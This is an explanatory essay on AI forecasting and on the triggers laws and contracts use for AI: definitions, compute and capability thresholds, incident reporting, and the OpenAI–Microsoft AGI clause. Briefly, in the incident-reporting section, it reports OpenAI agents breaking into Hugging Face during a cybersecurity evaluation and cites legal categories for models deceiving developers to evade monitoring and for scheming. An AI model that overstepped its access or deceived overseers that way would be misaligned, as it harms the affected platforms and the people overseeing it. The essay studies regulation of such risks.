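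The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was closer, with a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later.

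Aggressive forecasters have been wrong too, in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, their group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, but METR's autumn estimates implied exactly that speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

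METR's estimate is rough, however. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. So the August forecast may not have been wrong. If one organisation's rough estimate settles a question, the answer may change when that organisation revises its estimate.

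Forecasts about the economy did much better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster should therefore not correct every AI forecast in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has few settled forecasts to learn from. Metaculus has settled a question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release (it did not), but that question was about a company's announcement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

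### A question to reuse

Suppose a colleague claims that AI will soon be able to do most freelance work on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, with its 240 real projects, offers a way to settle this. The question could be: "Will one AI agent complete at least 80% of the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2027?" The two people would also write down these rules:

- **Measure:** the share of projects that reviewers judge a reasonable client would accept, using the 240 projects in the index on the day of the bet.
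- **Level:** 192 projects or more, with no rounding up.
- **System:** a single agent that any business can buy, without human help, at a cost of no more than $200 per project, the median price that the freelancers charged.
- **Source:** a score from human reviewers that the index's own researchers publish by 31 March 2028. A developer's own score or an AI judge's verdict does not count.
- **Doubtful cases:** a named third person decides within a month. If the researchers stop running the index or replace its projects before the deadline, the bet is off.

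The last rule is there because of the Loebner Prize. The cost limit stops a company from winning with a system no client would pay for. The 80% threshold is well above the best score so far, 41.3%, because with a threshold of 45% the bet might be settled within weeks.

The trend gives a starting point for estimating the chance. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. In odds, that is a 27-fold rise, from about 0.026 to 0.70. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4, requires a further 5.7-fold rise, which would take about six months at the same pace. The trend points to the middle of 2027, well before the deadline. The remaining projects are probably the hardest, though, and reviewers might reject some of them even if another person had done the work. Each side should write down a probability before the next score comes out.

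A "yes" would show that AI can do these projects, but clients might still hire people. A forecast about jobs needs a second question, such as whether Upwork clients will spend at least 30% less on freelancers in the same categories in 2028 than in 2026, after inflation. That question needs its own data source and its own rule for how to settle it if Upwork stops publishing the figures.

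## Writing a legal or contractual trigger

A trigger is a condition in a law or contract that sets off duties or rights. Like a forecast question, it needs a measure and someone to judge the result. But money or legal duties depend on the outcome, so the people affected have reason to arrange their products, accounts or wording to get the result they prefer. Lawmakers have drawn one line between AI and other software, and another between ordinary AI and models that need special rules.

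### What counts as AI in EU law

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them, so it imposes no duties on a simple program that falls outside the definition. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 split the definition into seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, may adapt after release, has objectives, infers how to produce outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings through those outputs. An ordinary payroll program has nearly all of these, since it runs by itself every month and changes people's bank balances. Adaptation is optional, so it is mainly inference that separates AI from other software.

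Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a trained model, but the Act's preamble also uses it for how a system gets its method, whether by learning from data or by reasoning from encoded knowledge. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The definition therefore leaves out ELIZA, because Weizenbaum wrote all its rules, but covers a chatbot built on an LLM, because its method came from training.

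This test depends much more on where a program's rules came from than on how the program affects people. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to people who earn under €20,000. If the bank's managers chose that figure, the software is ordinary automation. If a program found the figure by searching old repayment records, the software is arguably AI, even though applicants get the same decisions.

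The guidelines leave out four groups of simple systems:

- programs that speed up established mathematical optimisation, for example by approximating a slow physics simulation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or charting last year's sales
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a handwritten formula
- simple prediction, such as forecasting a shop's sales as the average of past sales

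Going by the chess example, Deep Blue would probably not count as AI in the EU. But a lawyer could argue that it would, because its developers tuned parts of its scoring formula on games between masters.

Logistic regression is harder to classify. It gives each fact about a person a weight, learned from past data, and adds up the weights to predict a yes or a no. Banks have used it for decades to score borrowers, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. But the guidelines mention regression among the established methods that fall outside the definition. A bank could read that as an exemption, and a regulator could answer that the exemption covers regression only as a tool for optimisation. The difference matters because most of the 50 or so systems for predicting people's behaviour that Narayanan and Kapoor collected relied on old statistical methods like this one. The guidelines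 do not bind the courts, so the question will stay open until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it.

### Automation sold as AI

A vendor in the EU may gain by avoiding the label "AI", but companies in the United States have used it to attract investors and customers. US authorities have pursued several of them for falsely claiming to have AI.

| Company | What it told investors or customers | What the authorities alleged |
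|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI could complete a purchase at any online shop | It automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in the Philippines did them by hand |
| Presto Automation, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take orders | People had to step in on the vast majority of orders |
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its machine learning used clients' own data to choose investments | It did not have that capability |
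| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot | It was a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's |

Federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud in April 2025, after the company raised more than $40 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Delphia $225,000 in 2024 and closed the Presto case in January 2025 without a fine. The Federal Trade Commission got $193,000 from DoNotPay.

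None of these cases needed a legal definition of AI, because fraud and consumer law depend on whether a statement was false or unsupported and whether it mattered to the people who relied on it. For Nate and Presto, the important evidence was how often a person did the work. DoNotPay did use AI, but it made a claim about quality that it had not checked. A buyer can likewise leave the word "AI" out of the contract. The seller could instead promise that its staff will handle no more than 5% of orders in any month, and give the buyer the right to inspect the records.

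### Counting the operations in a training run

Lawmakers have most often identified exceptional models by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act use 10<sup>26</sup>. A chip doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, and 25,000 such chips would take about 46 days.

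A developer knows this number before it releases the model, and usually before training starts. The number comes from the company's own records, so nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, calls such thresholds "one of the best options available" for identifying models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is more guarded, treating computing as an imperfect proxy for risk because some large models are harmless, some small ones are not, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but requires much less of developers.

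Changes in training have made computing a weaker proxy for a model's ability. Epoch AI explains that pre-training once accounted for 90–99% of the computing, and that more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now also get large gains from reinforcement learning and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses it to generate training data for a small model that takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If regulators count only the small model's own training, that model falls far below the American threshold, although much of its ability came from a model above the threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

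The American threshold looks badly placed in light of a figure Anthropic published in December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's further remark that in many cases "they used considerably less" and notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have crossed the threshold. Even so, a law based on 10<sup>26</sup> could miss several of the year's strongest models.

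backslashN drew a more worrying conclusion about international agreements. Some proposals would let research on algorithms stay public because inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to use the results. If strong models need less computing than the proposals assumed, clusters too small for inspectors to watch could train them sooner.

Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest. The existing estimates can also be wrong. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude.

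McCandlish also explained that since June Anthropic has proposed lowering the line to 10<sup>25</sup>. He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That counts in the proposal's favour, but a lower line would cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028, too many for a regulator with twenty staff to examine closely.

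Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, or about 14 to 16 models a year. With Astra as the largest, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, almost the same as the American one, and it would miss many of the same Claude models. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but it doesn't account for efficient training.

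The EU's version works better because the Commission can use judgment as well as the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities and how many businesses use it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

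Some developers want a measure closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pre-training loss, a model's average penalty when it predicts text. People often express this as perplexity, *e*<sup>loss</sup>. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would not go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the exchange of data and published his company's own curve, but listed drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the source of much of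 its programming skill. It also depends on the text used, so two companies' figures are comparable only if they measure loss on the same text.

### What a model can do

Many developers have policies that trigger precautions when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The year 2024 serves as a fixed baseline, as 2016 does in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

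In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, the test was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but had decided that it could no longer rule it out. How a trigger treats doubt matters a great deal, because tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. Counting doubt as a yes gives a company a reason to pay for better tests, while counting it as a no rewards a company for testing badly.

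A capability threshold is much closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is. Its weakness is that the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and finding that a model has crossed the threshold costs the company money or delays a launch. SB 53 helps a little by requiring the largest developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can still write a framework that is easy to comply with.

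### When something has already gone wrong

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. California's list includes losing control of a model when this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has a looser list that also covers threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

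Incident triggers rest on real events rather than guesses about what a model might do. However, they come too late to prevent the first accident, and the developer, who usually learns of it first, would rather understate it. An incident trigger can also be weakened by combining it with another trigger. California's reporting duty, for example, covers only models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to IT之家, McCandlish noted that relying on the computing threshold alone had left that incident outside regulation. An incident rule works better without a size limit, since a break-in by a small model causes as much trouble as one by a large model.

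### Naming a single model

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two specific models instead of applying general criteria. In a letter Anthropic received that day, it told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

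CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. The models had been under the order for 18 days when the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

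An order that names a model is the fastest and clearest kind of trigger. Nobody had to calculate whether Fable 5 was covered. But a company that has not received such a letter cannot tell from it whether its next model will be targeted, and Anthropic could hardly dispute evidence that the letter did not describe. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, take the episode as a sign that AI's abilities are advancing far faster than the institutions that govern it. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that the government had a legal power it could use within hours but had not published a standard for when to use it. Such an order would be easier to defend if the government had to state its reasons, at least to a court in private, and if the order expired after a month unless renewed.

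### The AGI clause

The best-documented attempt to write AGI into a contract was between OpenAI and Microsoft. It lasted almost seven years, and both companies ended up preferring fixed dates to an AGI trigger.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised that AGI, defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it needed money for computing, so it took $1 billion from Microsoft and agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collects the wording from OpenAI's website over the years. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to a Verge news item reproduced in techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026),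 the 36-page agreement used the charter's definition almost word for word.

That definition suits a mission statement, but in a contract it raises questions that could cost billions of dollars. As Hanna complained, it does not specify which work counts. It also leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether a system has to do the work or only be able to. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI would leave the decision to the six directors of its non-profit, and that Microsoft would have no rights to the new system once they decided the company had "attained AGI". Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board such a specific question was unusual but legally sound. He foresaw a possible "big dispute" between the non-profit's mission and Microsoft's interest in profit. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy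 objected that arguing over who would declare AGI made it seem that AGI was possible.

Half of those six directors worked for OpenAI. That November, the other three and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days with a new board. Court filings described by GeekWire show Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, rejecting candidates for the new board by text message. "Strong strong no," Scott wrote about one of them. Microsoft had no board seat or vote, yet it was helping to choose the people who could end its rights. Nothing in the filings suggests that the AGI clause was the reason. Still, a contract gives one party little security if the other can help to replace, within days, the people who decide whether the trigger has been met.

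The two companies had meanwhile added a second condition in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024. Under it, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems with the *ability* to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the definition about work, and notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The condition protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could not end the licence before it was able to pay its investors in full. It was less precise than the $100 billion figure suggests, because an auditor can confirm profits that a company has made, but whether its systems are able to make that much is a forecast.

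OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and it always had an incentive to do so because it would get its technology back. Microsoft had the opposite incentive and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

The companies rewrote the deal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. The verdict also became less important, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway.

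The panel was an improvement, but the announcement left much unspecified. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not disclosing the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI. The panel would check a declaration from OpenAI, and the announcement mentioned no way for Microsoft or anyone else to request a ruling. One part of the deal used a much clearer test. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before any declaration, its models would have to stay within limits on computing, measured in operations.

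In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI will continue to pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and they were almost certainly right.

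| Date | Condition | Who decides | What a yes would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | Also the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Not reported | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods end |
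| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

Both sides gave something up. OpenAI can now sell its models freely through other cloud companies, which the old terms allowed only after AGI. In return, it lost the chance to end the payments early by successfully declaring AGI. The freedom to use other clouds was valuable. According to Huxiu, Microsoft had taken in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, $23 billion of it from selling computing. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, no payment depended on it. Under the October 2025 terms, lawyers might have argued over whether his remark counted as a declaration.

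### Drafting a clause that holds

A clause about AI is easiest to defend when the person who decides gains nothing from the answer, both sides can see the evidence, and the contract still works if they never agree. OpenAI's first clause met none of these conditions.

Suppose a hospital pays a fixed fee for software that drafts discharge letters, the summaries patients take home, and agrees to double the fee once the software is "as good as a doctor". Neither side should judge when that happens, because the vendor would earn more and the hospital would pay more. They could have two doctors from another hospital compare 200 pairs of letters a month. Each pair would have one letter by the software and one by a doctor for the same patient, and the reviewers would not be told which is which. Software as good as a doctor should win about half the comparisons. The hospital would choose the patients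 at random, because the vendor would pick simple cases if it could choose.

The number of attempts matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the software is slightly worse than the doctors and would win 47% of comparisons in the long run. With 200 pairs, it would still reach 50% by luck in about one month in five. If one good month were enough, the vendor would have a better than 99% chance of collecting the higher fee at least once in two years. Requiring three good months in a row would cut that chance to about 17%. A seriously dangerous error, such as the wrong dose of a drug, should block the higher fee for that month whatever the average, because the quality of the other letters doesn't help the patient who was harmed.

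The contract also needs a deadline. If the software has not passed by the end of 2028, or if the other hospital stops supplying judges, the test could end and the fee could rise by a fixed 25%. The parties should agree on that figure at the start, before either knows how good the software will be.
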